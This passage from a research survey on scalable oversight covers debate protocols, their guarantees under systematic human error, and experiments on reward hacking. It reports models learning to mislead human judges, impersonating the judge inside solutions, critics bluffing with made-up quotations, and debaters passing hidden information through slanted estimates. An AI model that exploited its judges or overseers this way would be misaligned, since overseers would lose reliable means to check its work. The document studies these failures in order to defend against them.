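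On one failed puzzle, 41 players worked for ten minutes each, nearly seven hours in total, and left one wrong line of code in the program. The program was too long for a player to find the error in that time. The error was accidental, but a deliberate one would have been just as hard to find. One participant remembered making the most progress when earlier players had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On other puzzles, reading the notes took the full ten minutes.

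Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim, whether true or false, from smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge estimated how likely their step was to hold, and the system accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

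The first expert was in effect an attacker on the 25 false claims out of 49, so this was a small test of security as well as ability. Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and the best settings, the system accepted one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The researchers chose those settings after seeing the results, and small changes to them made a large difference. With the settings they used to study the mistakes, the system accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

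Requiring every step to pass rejects more valid arguments as arguments get longer. The two-level arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and the system accepted 42% of the true claims. If steps passed or failed independently, each valid step passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, a valid argument with 20 steps would pass less than 2% of the time. Each step of a 100-step argument would have to pass about 99% of the time for the argument to be accepted as often as these short ones. More judges per step would help only where their mistakes were random, and the experiment already used about 32 judgements for each claim about a one-page review.

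The false claims that got through show what a narrow view hides. One was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation and t the whole review. The researchers describe the pattern as

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The quotation makes the claim look likely, but the full review shows that it is almost certainly false. The evidence against it was scattered across the review, which might run to 5,000 characters, so the second expert could not fit it into a 200-character quotation. In eight of the nine cases, judges had also failed to notice that key evidence was missing. The second expert could reply only with quotations, which cannot show that something is absent. Ought proposed letting critics explain the flaw in their own words.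 This would probably help, but it would also give an attacker posing as a critic more opportunity to mislead.

All of these judges saw far more than Christiano's safe limit allows. A 200-character quotation is about 35 words, so by Saunders's conversion it has roughly 10<sup>28</sup> possible forms, close to the size Christiano considered unsafe. Judges usually saw several at once. A low-bandwidth overseer would have to split each of these steps many more times, but the judges already found it hard to see how the pieces fitted together.

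Some of the loss may come from people being bad at dividing tasks. *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks* proposes training an AI system to divide them, rewarding it for correct final answers and requiring that a weaker model can handle each piece. This could recover some of the lost ability. But an attacker may still be able to exploit a piece that a weak model can usually handle, and the system that divides the task would also decide what each judge sees.

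## Does debate reach the truth when the judge errs systematically?

In debate, the two debaters divide up the question and so choose what the human judge sees. Theorists have proved that debate can still reach the right answer, but their proofs assume either that the judge's answers are correct or that the overall argument can tolerate wrong ones. Both assumptions are doubtful once a debater has learned which questions people get wrong. Newer protocols deal well with false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find, but they do less about a judge who is reliably mistaken.

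### The person as an oracle

The theory starts from a computation too large to run in practice. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a contract is safe to sign, and splits the question in two, then splits each half again, for 20 levels. This produces about a million small questions. A person, H, answers each one, and a program, M, combines the answers into a verdict, written M(H). Complexity theorists call H an oracle, meaning a black box that M can query without a description of how it works.

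Debaters follow one disputed branch down the 20 levels of this computation, so the person answers one question instead of a million.

Debate is safe only if M(H) is a good verdict and training produces debaters whose answers agree with it. Most of the theory is about the second condition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. A theorem that honesty wins therefore means that the winner agrees with M(H). If people are systematically wrong, debate can work as designed and still reach the same wrong answer.

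How many wrong answers it takes to change M's decision depends on how M combines the answers. If M approves the contract only when all million answers are favourable, one wrong answer is enough to reject a good contract, and the opposing debater has a strong incentive to steer the debate towards it. If M follows the majority and 60% of the correct answers are favourable, about 100,000 answers would have to be wrong to change the decision.

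*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, and left open how quickly debate gets worse as the judge departs from the ideal. Such a bug could be an ordinary weakness, such as the anchoring, deference to jargon, overlooked fallacies and preference for longer arguments considered in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). Threats and bribes could also work, even if the debater cannot carry them out, as long as the judge believes it can.

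One advantage of debate over a single adviser is that the other debater can warn the judge about a trick. But the warning only helps if the judge can still consider it. In a buffer overflow, a crafted message takes over the program that reads it. If people had a similar weakness, a debater's message could take over the judge before the other debater could give a warning.

### Letting the critic overrule the person

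In May 2025 Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, proposed a way to build some tolerance for human error into the protocol itself. His post for AISI, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people make few mistakes but that nobody knows where they are. If μ is a probability distribution over questions, the assumption is

Pr<sub>x∼μ</sub>[H(x) is wrong] ≤ ε.

Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also chooses a rule R that rejects some questions. He can choose any R that rejects at most a fraction ε of the questions, measured by μ. Whenever the debate reaches a rejected question, Bob replaces the person's answer with any answer he likes.

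This is deliberately hard on Alice. If the assumption holds, Bob can reject exactly the questions that people get wrong and write in the right answers. An argument that survives everything Bob could do also survives this, so its conclusion follows from correct answers. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her claim is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

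Irving was less sure what happens when debaters have limited computing power, as real ones do. Such debaters can take account only of sets of questions that they can describe efficiently. For example, Bob might know that people often misjudge questions about liability but have no usable rule for picking out which ones. The protocol therefore works best when Bob understands people's weaknesses at least as well as Alice does.

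### Questioning a frozen copy

R contains a yes-or-no decision for every possible question, so Bob can't write it down. Irving's solution borrows cross-examination, a technique that lets one debater question a separate copy of another, here called Cliff.

1. The debaters receive the main question.
2. The system saves a snapshot of Bob, which is Cliff.
3. To find out whether R rejects a question, the system asks Cliff. It then resets Cliff to the snapshot, so he remembers nothing from one question to the next.
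4. The system draws questions at random from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
5. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob may rewrite the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

The resets stop Bob from changing his rule to suit how a debate is going. Alice can also predict what Cliff will reject and plan her argument around it. The check in step 4 takes few resources because it needs no human answers. If the limit is 1%, a Cliff at the limit should reject about 100 of 10,000 sampled questions, give or take 10 or so, while one who rejected 2% would reject about 200.

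The difficulty is that Cliff has to be ready for everything before the debate starts. Irving suggested it might be possible to build Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but he didn't know how. Different branches can lead to the same question, so the system can't simply give each branch its own share of the rejections.

### Right 99% of the time

The larger problem is the choice of μ, because trained debaters can steer towards the questions that people get wrong. Suppose a person answers 99% of a million equally common questions correctly. If every debate ends on one of the other 10,000, the person is wrong every time, even though they would score about 99% on a random sample of the million.

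Irving distinguishes the natural distribution of questions, roughly the ones people normally receive, from the distribution that trained debaters produce. Developers can observe the second distribution by watching the debaters, but a judge's good record on ordinary questions is no evidence of a low error rate on the debaters' questions. The assumption of a low error rate is more believable for the natural distribution, but developers may not know what that distribution is.

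Both choices cause problems for the rewriting rule. If the 1% limit applies to the questions that debaters actually produce, Bob can correct only one answer in a hundred, though all of them may be wrong. If it applies to ordinary questions, Bob can safely correct all 10,000 errors, but he can also overwrite any honest argument that rests on fewer than 10,000 questions. Even if every answer favoured Alice and she needed only a majority, her argument would have to use more than 20,000 different questions to survive Bob's changes.

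Wei Dai made a similar objection in the comments using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will eventually stop, which no real program can do in general. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a program T stops, they can consult the oracle, and μ treats all programs as equally likely. Only a tiny fraction of programs have anything to do with T, so Bob can reject every question that would help Alice. She can then win only if she could have proved her claim without the oracle. The objection depends on Bob choosing his rule after seeing the main question, and Dai asked whether he does. In the version with Cliff he does, because the system takes the snapshot after the question arrives.

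It is unclear how far this carries over to people. Questions about contracts probably overlap more than questions about arbitrary programs, and a broad argument might draw on many of them. But the objection is right about the method's drawback, which is that it rejects sound arguments that depend on a narrow set of facts.

Dai also asked how anyone could set ε when there is often no correct answer to compare people's answers with. Irving replied that a team with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, which gives some idea of the error rate if developers also know μ. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

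The first reply misses any errors that the experts share. The second finds the largest ε that still allows useful work, which may be smaller than the guarantee requires. If people err on 3% of questions and useful work stops once ε passes 1%, developers will set ε at about 1% and the guarantee won't apply.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate can fail even when the judge makes no mistakes. In the standard example, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, Alice claims that a very large number x is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. Bob can quickly show that she is wrong, because the Miller–Rabin test detects that a number has factors without finding them. Alice then divides the numbers below x into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor.

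At least one of these claims is false, but no publicly known method finds such factors quickly, so Bob has to guess which claim it is. If he picks a range with no factor, Alice's claim about that range is true and she wins. If he picks correctly, she divides the range again and he has to guess again. For a number with hundreds of digits, he would need so many correct guesses in a row that he has no realistic chance of winning.

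This is an obfuscated argument, a false argument that a debater has divided up so that neither side can locate the flaw. Alice needs no special knowledge to make one, since she can't find the factor either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that such arguments emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments, so training may well produce them unprompted. An earlier protocol avoided them by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check, but this gives up much of debate's efficiency.

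Prover-estimator debate moves the task of finding an error from Bob to Alice. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, without looking for the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim for which she thinks his probability is wrong and states whether it is too high or too low.

Suppose there are ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If a person then judges the subclaim directly, she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she earns

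0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If all ten were true and Alice knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time. Bob therefore loses if he doubts things that Alice knows, but he can safely doubt an argument that she doesn't understand. In longer debates, most rounds compare Bob's new probabilities with his earlier ones, and only the last round uses a human judgement.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can, with not too much more effort than hers, find probabilities that she can't reliably improve on. The bound on his effort includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the result is practical only for small q.

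The protocol also requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρδ probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a δ probability of being wrong. A small ρ means that the conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on any small set of subclaims. Without a stable argument, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest one still can't expect to win. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a version from July 2026 corrected the error.

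Even when the theorem's assumptions hold, the reward for honesty may be small. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> in a debate of depth d, where the last round is worth up to 1. With ρ = 4 and d = 10, this is about one four-millionth. This is only a lower bound, but noise in real training could easily hide a signal that weak.

### How much one wrong answer can matter

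*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the probabilities with random checks. In its example, an AI system claims that most of the correct published papers on a subject support a modelling assumption. Alice says which papers support it. Bob can then show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or he can pick a paper at random from those she counted and continue the debate about that one.

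Suppose there are 99 papers and a debater's overall claim about them is false. The more support she claimed, the more of her subclaims must be false, and the easier it is to catch her.

| What Alice claims | Subclaims that must be false if she is wrong | Chance that one random check finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 of 50 | 2% |
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 of 66 | 26% |
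| All 99 papers support it | 50 of 99 | 51% |

The second row corresponds to a ρ of about 4. When papers rest on further evidence, the debate continues to that evidence, and Bob's chances at each level multiply. With ρ = 4 and five levels, Bob follows a lie all the way to the bottom in about one in 1,024 debates. Around 4,700 debates would give him a 99% chance of doing so at least once. That requires many human judgements, but far fewer than the 99<sup>5</sup>, or about 9.5 billion, needed to check everything.

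This protocol suits an adversarial setting better than the older prover-estimator debate does. Prover-estimator debate's guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over questions, so lying could still win on a few, and an attacker would look for those. In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does.

Stability also limits how far the person's own mistakes can spread. If each final answer has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, five levels with ρ = 4 can multiply this by up to 1,024, to about a 10% chance of a wrong verdict. This is tolerable, but it assumes that mistakes are roughly random. Alice chooses the subclaims, and if she can choose ones that people reliably misjudge, the error rate in the formula is close to 100% and the bound is useless.

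Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better while treating human judgement as a black box. They conclude that theorists will have to relax this assumption to make further progress. One way would be to build information about which questions people get wrong into the protocol, though the same information would also help an attacker.

### When the person carries out a check badly

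Zhang and colleagues allow for human error in their model, in which one AI system defends a claim and a person checks parts of it. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed. The guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, and somebody has to supply both rates for each use.

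Suppose that a quarter of the possible checks would reveal the flaw in a false claim, and that the human judge overlooks a revealed flaw 20% of the time. Each random check then has a 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, chance of catching the false claim, which has about a 4% chance of surviving 14 checks. But the judge may also reject a true claim by mistake at any check. If this happens in 1% of checks, a true claim survives all 14 about 87% of the time, but if it happens in 5%, the claim survives less than half the time.

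Smaller checks can help with both kinds of mistake because they are easier to carry out. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the guarantees cover five small random checks of a matrix calculation, but not redoing the whole calculation once with the same total effort. However, they assumed the difficulty of each task, and their simulations used AI systems in place of people.

The guarantee against false claims holds for any strategy the AI system uses, but only if the supplied numbers also hold for any strategy. Suppose the system learns to present flaws so that the person overlooks 90% of them. Each check then exposes the false claim only 2.5% of the time, and the claim survives 14 checks about 70% of the time. Numbers measured on ordinary material wouldn't reveal this. Developers would need a bound on how often people make mistakes when someone is trying to mislead them, and the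 experiments on persuasion and altered images don't provide one.

### Judges with different weaknesses

Adding judges is an old remedy for individual error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the idea to the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 considered votes on questions with two possible answers. More votes help only when each is usually right and their errors are independent, and a crafted input can break both conditions.

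A jury whose members have different weaknesses might restore some independence between their errors, which would make judge hacking (winning approval through a judge's errors) harder. Suppose one crafted input in 1,000 fools any given judge. If three judges had entirely separate weaknesses, an input would fool at least two of them about three times in a million, so an attacker would need around 330,000 tries instead of 1,000. But if one input in 10,000 exploits a weakness that all three share, the attacker needs only about 10,000 tries, and adding more judges with the same weakness won't raise that number.

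Copies of one AI model make a particularly poor jury. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model judged 46.3% of cases correctly alone and 48.2% as a jury of five copies. More accurate models had biases too. One changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

People and AI models differ more from each other than two models do, but they still share many mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human committees and those of a model, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. The human committee and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of items, whereas independent errors would have coincided on about 13%. The lower correlation makes a mixed jury worth having, but these were ordinary items. Training debaters against the jury's verdicts would reward them for finding weaknesses its members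 share.

Disagreement within the jury could at least serve as a warning sign, though a noisy one, because honest experts also disagree. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how relevant one experiment is to whether a new AI system is scheming. They expect some questions like this to remain in dispute however finely a protocol divides the research. A rule that rejected every disputed subclaim would stop some attacks, but it would also discard much sound research.

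### Winning honestly with a second aim

A debate can leave a careful judge with an untested belief even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses an example to introduce the problem of a debater that pursues a hidden aim while still doing its official task well. The debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true, and several true arguments would prove it. A debater who wanted people to blame the maintenance crew could choose the evidence that points towards neglect. The judge would reach the right verdict and might also come to blame the crew, although nobody had tested that claim.

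The simplest demonstration is a search for any marked item in a list. One half of the list contains three times as many marked items as the other, and a hidden fact determines which half. A program that picks items at random until it finds a marked one always answers correctly, but its answer comes from the half with more marked items three times out of four, which reveals something about the hidden fact. A program that knew the fact could strengthen this signal by searching one half more often, and every answer would still be correct.

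The main theorem is about a debater passing on a hidden fact through her probability estimates, which is narrower than choosing between true statements. In this version of debate, Alice estimates the probability of each step in a long computation, and Bob may challenge any estimate. Bob has to allow for small errors because both debaters work from random samples. Alice exploits this by shifting every estimate slightly up if the hidden fact is true and slightly down if it is false. If the shift is small enough, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation gives. The information she passes on grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift.

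Even in the least sensitive computations that the theorem covers, a permitted shift must be smaller than 1 part in 2,400, so revealing much information would take on the order of six million steps. Debate is meant for computations of that length, but the information would still come out slowly. The theorem also doesn't measure how much harm that information could do. Better evidence that true statements can mislead comes from the two-square game, in which players saw only real rewards, and from the image experiment in which a lone adviser misled the judge with genuine parts of the picture.

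Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over many recent steps as well as single estimates. Over 100 steps, this detects a steady shift about ten times smaller than a check on one step could. An honest Alice defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who shifts her estimates by a detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time. The check requires more work from the verifier and could miss shifts that average out to zero. It also wouldn't affect the debater in the bridge example, who never has to misstate a probability.

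## What happens when a model is trained to win a judge's approval?

In recent experiments, models trained without a critic to win an AI judge's approval learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Training a critic alongside the model largely prevented this on mathematics problems, but only after the developers limited how much the critic could write. The evidence about human judges is older, and it is weaker because the main study's training set-up had serious flaws.

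### An attack that nobody plans

Researchers had hoped that an overseer that was smarter than the system in training, and could see some of that system's reasoning, might protect itself by noticing a plan to deceive it. Wei Dai pointed out that there may be no such plan. Suppose a model that drafts contracts starts to think about something unrelated to its reviewer, and this happens to produce wording that triggers a flaw in the reviewer's judgement. The wording earns a high reward, so training makes that line of thought more common, but a reviewer who reads the model's thoughts will find nothing about reviewers in them.

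One reply to Dai was that training changes a model gradually, so the overseer could inspect successive versions and step in when an attack began to develop. Dai answered that a simple process with enough computing power could still find every attack eventually. The argument from gradual training also assumes that an early version of the attack looks wrong to the overseer. If the attack exploits a blind spot, each small step towards it may look like an improvement.

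Christiano thought developers could reduce the danger by keeping the trained model close to an imitation of the overseer. But he expected they would have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway, because searching many options for the one that scores best is too useful to give up. Dai thought such a search would be safer if the overseer ran it than if the training process did. An overseer can adapt its precautions to each case, while a training process applies the same ones everywhere.

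Ordinary review has a milder version of the same effect. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the errors left after training are mostly ones that reviewers miss. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. At first they catch half of all errors. If training removes exactly the errors they caught, 10 obvious and 90 subtle ones remain, and the same reviewers now catch only 18% of them. The work contains half as many errors as before, but the reviewers' approval is a much poorer guide to whether any are left.

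Some of the remaining errors may also be unlike any that people make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI researcher that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer might not think to check for it.

### People who approved more and judged worse

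Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this in people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge the models' output from before and after training. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

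The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programs, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the puzzle. The results of this crude rule correlated with the human judges' verdicts almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59, compared with 0.63).

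| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were correct barely changed. The last row matters most for security. On the reading task, judges approved fewer than half of the wrong answers before training and about two-thirds afterwards. If these errors were spread evenly over the questions, a majority vote among judges would have reduced them before training and increased them afterwards.

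The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't simply trying less hard. But the model had learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed simple tests. In one case, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the puzzle's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The model had never been shown the judges' tests, so it had learned something about what people check as well as how to satisfy the reward.

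Wen and colleagues also tested Dai's point, in effect, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, a probe scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at detecting a model that its developers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger phrase. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the programs from Wen and colleagues' model. This fits the idea that training can produce misleading work without producing anything that looks like an intention to mislead, though a better probe might still find a signal.

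The results may be weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they seem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they regard as major bugs. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but during training the model received only the first 482 or so. It therefore usually lacked the information needed to work out the right answer, and the reward models did not receive the passage at all. Without that information, a model can only guess, and it can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively for its guess.

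Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full passages, a newer model and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the part with human judges or retrain on the other two set-ups. The original team replied that cutting off long inputs is common, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates a person who has no time to check a long document.

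The second part of that reply is somewhat persuasive for amplified oversight, which is meant for work too long to check. But when an overseer cannot read a contract, the model usually can. In the original experiment, neither the model nor the judge had access to the passage's contents, so honesty could not have earned a reward. The study therefore shows that training against a poorly informed judge can produce text that misleads people, but not how often this happens when the model could have given a correct answer.

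### Adding an opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's amplified oversight team tested whether debate can prevent reward hacking, which means gaining reward without getting better at the task. An AI judge supplied the reward, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The team chose competition mathematics because each problem has a known answer. They used these answers to measure the results but kept them out of the debate training.

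The model in training was of the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. Training began with the model slightly below that level, but it soon overtook the judge. Each round of debate went as follows:

1. The model, in the role of Alice, writes a solution. Her private reasoning stays hidden.
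2. The same model, in the role of Bob, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides eight times, independently, whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, r, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

The comparison run left out Bob, so the judge saw only the solution. A third run rewarded Alice for matching the true answer, which gives a rough upper bound on performance.

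Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. It is calculated from four counts: right solutions the judge accepts (true positives, TP), wrong solutions it rejects (true negatives, TN), wrong solutions it accepts (false positives, FP) and right solutions it rejects (false negatives, FN).

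MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The average reward, which is the share of solutions accepted, is 0.69, and the MCC is also about 0.69. If the model then learns to make wrong solutions look good, so that the judge accepts 27 of the 30, the reward rises to 0.90 and the MCC falls to 0, although still only 70 solutions are right.

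Something like this happened in the run without Bob, where reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. Alice learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

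With Bob present, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Peak accuracy rose by only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider stable accuracy more important than this gain, because developers without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

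Part of that stability may come from slower training. To keep two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. By any given step, debate had therefore put less pressure on Alice to find the judge's weaknesses, which could delay hacking as well as learning. Slower training is less likely to explain the higher peak. A solo run slowed by the same amount would show how much the critic contributed.

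Other ways of helping the judge did worse than the plain solo run. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, as raters do in RLHF, Alice learned to exploit it faster. Asking her to divide solutions into short numbered steps, so that the judge could check each one easily, lowered peak accuracy and eventually led to more severe hacking. This is a reason for caution about proposals that rely on breaking work into small pieces for safety, although Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format also took effort away from the mathematics.

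They also tried telling Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy recovered to roughly its usual level. With a weak judge, overriding the instruction took about a fifth of the run. They describe this as a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt is easier to train away than a goal the model has learned, and a model with such a goal might behave well during training and act on the goal later.

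Hacking the judge also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Training on true answers raised reward much more on the training problems than on new ones, and this gap was smaller when a judge supplied the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that an AI judge's mistakes may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn a general exploit even if it worked on only a few of the training problems.

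### When the critic attacks the judge

The critic is also trained to win the judge's approval, so it can learn to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a companion post to the paper that accuracy then collapsed. The successful runs capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge without a restriction like this.

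The 150-word cap may be too short to explain a subtle error. It also didn't make Bob honest. His standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded anything. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. With the standard judge, the trivial complaints seldom won a majority of votes.

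A weaker judge was easier to fool. In another set of runs, the judge could not reason before answering and had to reply in under fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Alice alone hacked this judge quickly. Adding Bob helped, even though he now relied mostly on bluffs, such as made-up quotations from her solution. A third turn, in which Alice answered his critique, helped further. With this turn, Alice reached nearly the same accuracy under the weak judge as she had under the standard judge with only Bob's critique. The third turn brought no benefit with the standard judge.

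The extra turn did not make the exchange more honest. Alice used bold type, capitals and accusations against Bob in her replies. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the extra turn. One plausible reason is that someone who knows the solution's contents can easily refute a false quotation, so a reply can undo its effect even when both sides argue aggressively.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, and their critics exploited the judge much more successfully. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on school competition problems, using a much smaller Llama model as one of the judges. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge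 rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and judging them was nearly too easy, so neither side had much real skill left to learn. Wells and colleagues also limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think artificially weakened it. Their own model had harder problems and could improve honestly in both roles.

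Speaking last can't explain the difference by itself, because Bob also speaks last in Google DeepMind's two-turn version. The tight limit on his critiques probably matters more, given what happened without it. The two experiments also used different models, judges and training methods, so nobody can yet say how much each factor contributed.

Even so, the solutions in the experiment by Wells and colleagues became more accurate as the judge got worse. This can happen because training only requires correct solutions to earn more reward on average than wrong ones. A judge that rejects 90% of correct solutions and 97% of wrong ones is usually mistaken about correct work, but it still gives correct solutions more than three times as much reward on average. However, an overseer who uses debate to decide whether to sign a contract needs the verdict itself to be right.

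Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue in Bob's defence that it doesn't matter if he lies, as long as Alice's answers improve, because after training developers keep only her first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare him to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. But they admit that his shouting falls short of this ideal, and that limits on his writing may also suppress real objections.

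It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Preliminary runs at Google DeepMind with a fixed critic did no better than Alice alone. Kenton and colleagues cite another team that imitated training by generating many answers and keeping those the judge rated highest. That team found that a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic as well added little. This method is a weaker attack than training because it can only find tricks the model already sometimes produces, so a fixed critic may have been enough to counter it.

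### What makes a critic useful

A critic can help only if it has information that the judge lacks and the judge uses that information well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without training any models. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of that model could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this setup with consultancy, in which the first model defended its own solution without a critic.

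The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In these three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the arguments without testing them.

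| Strong model and judge | Correct verdicts that the judge checked: consultancy | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it has only five pairs and both conditions fail together in two of them. In an update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics and found that a critic helped in five of eight cases. One of the new successes is doubtful, because the critic did no more than undo the harm done by the adviser's defence. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 with the adviser's defence (consultancy), and 0.746 with a critic.

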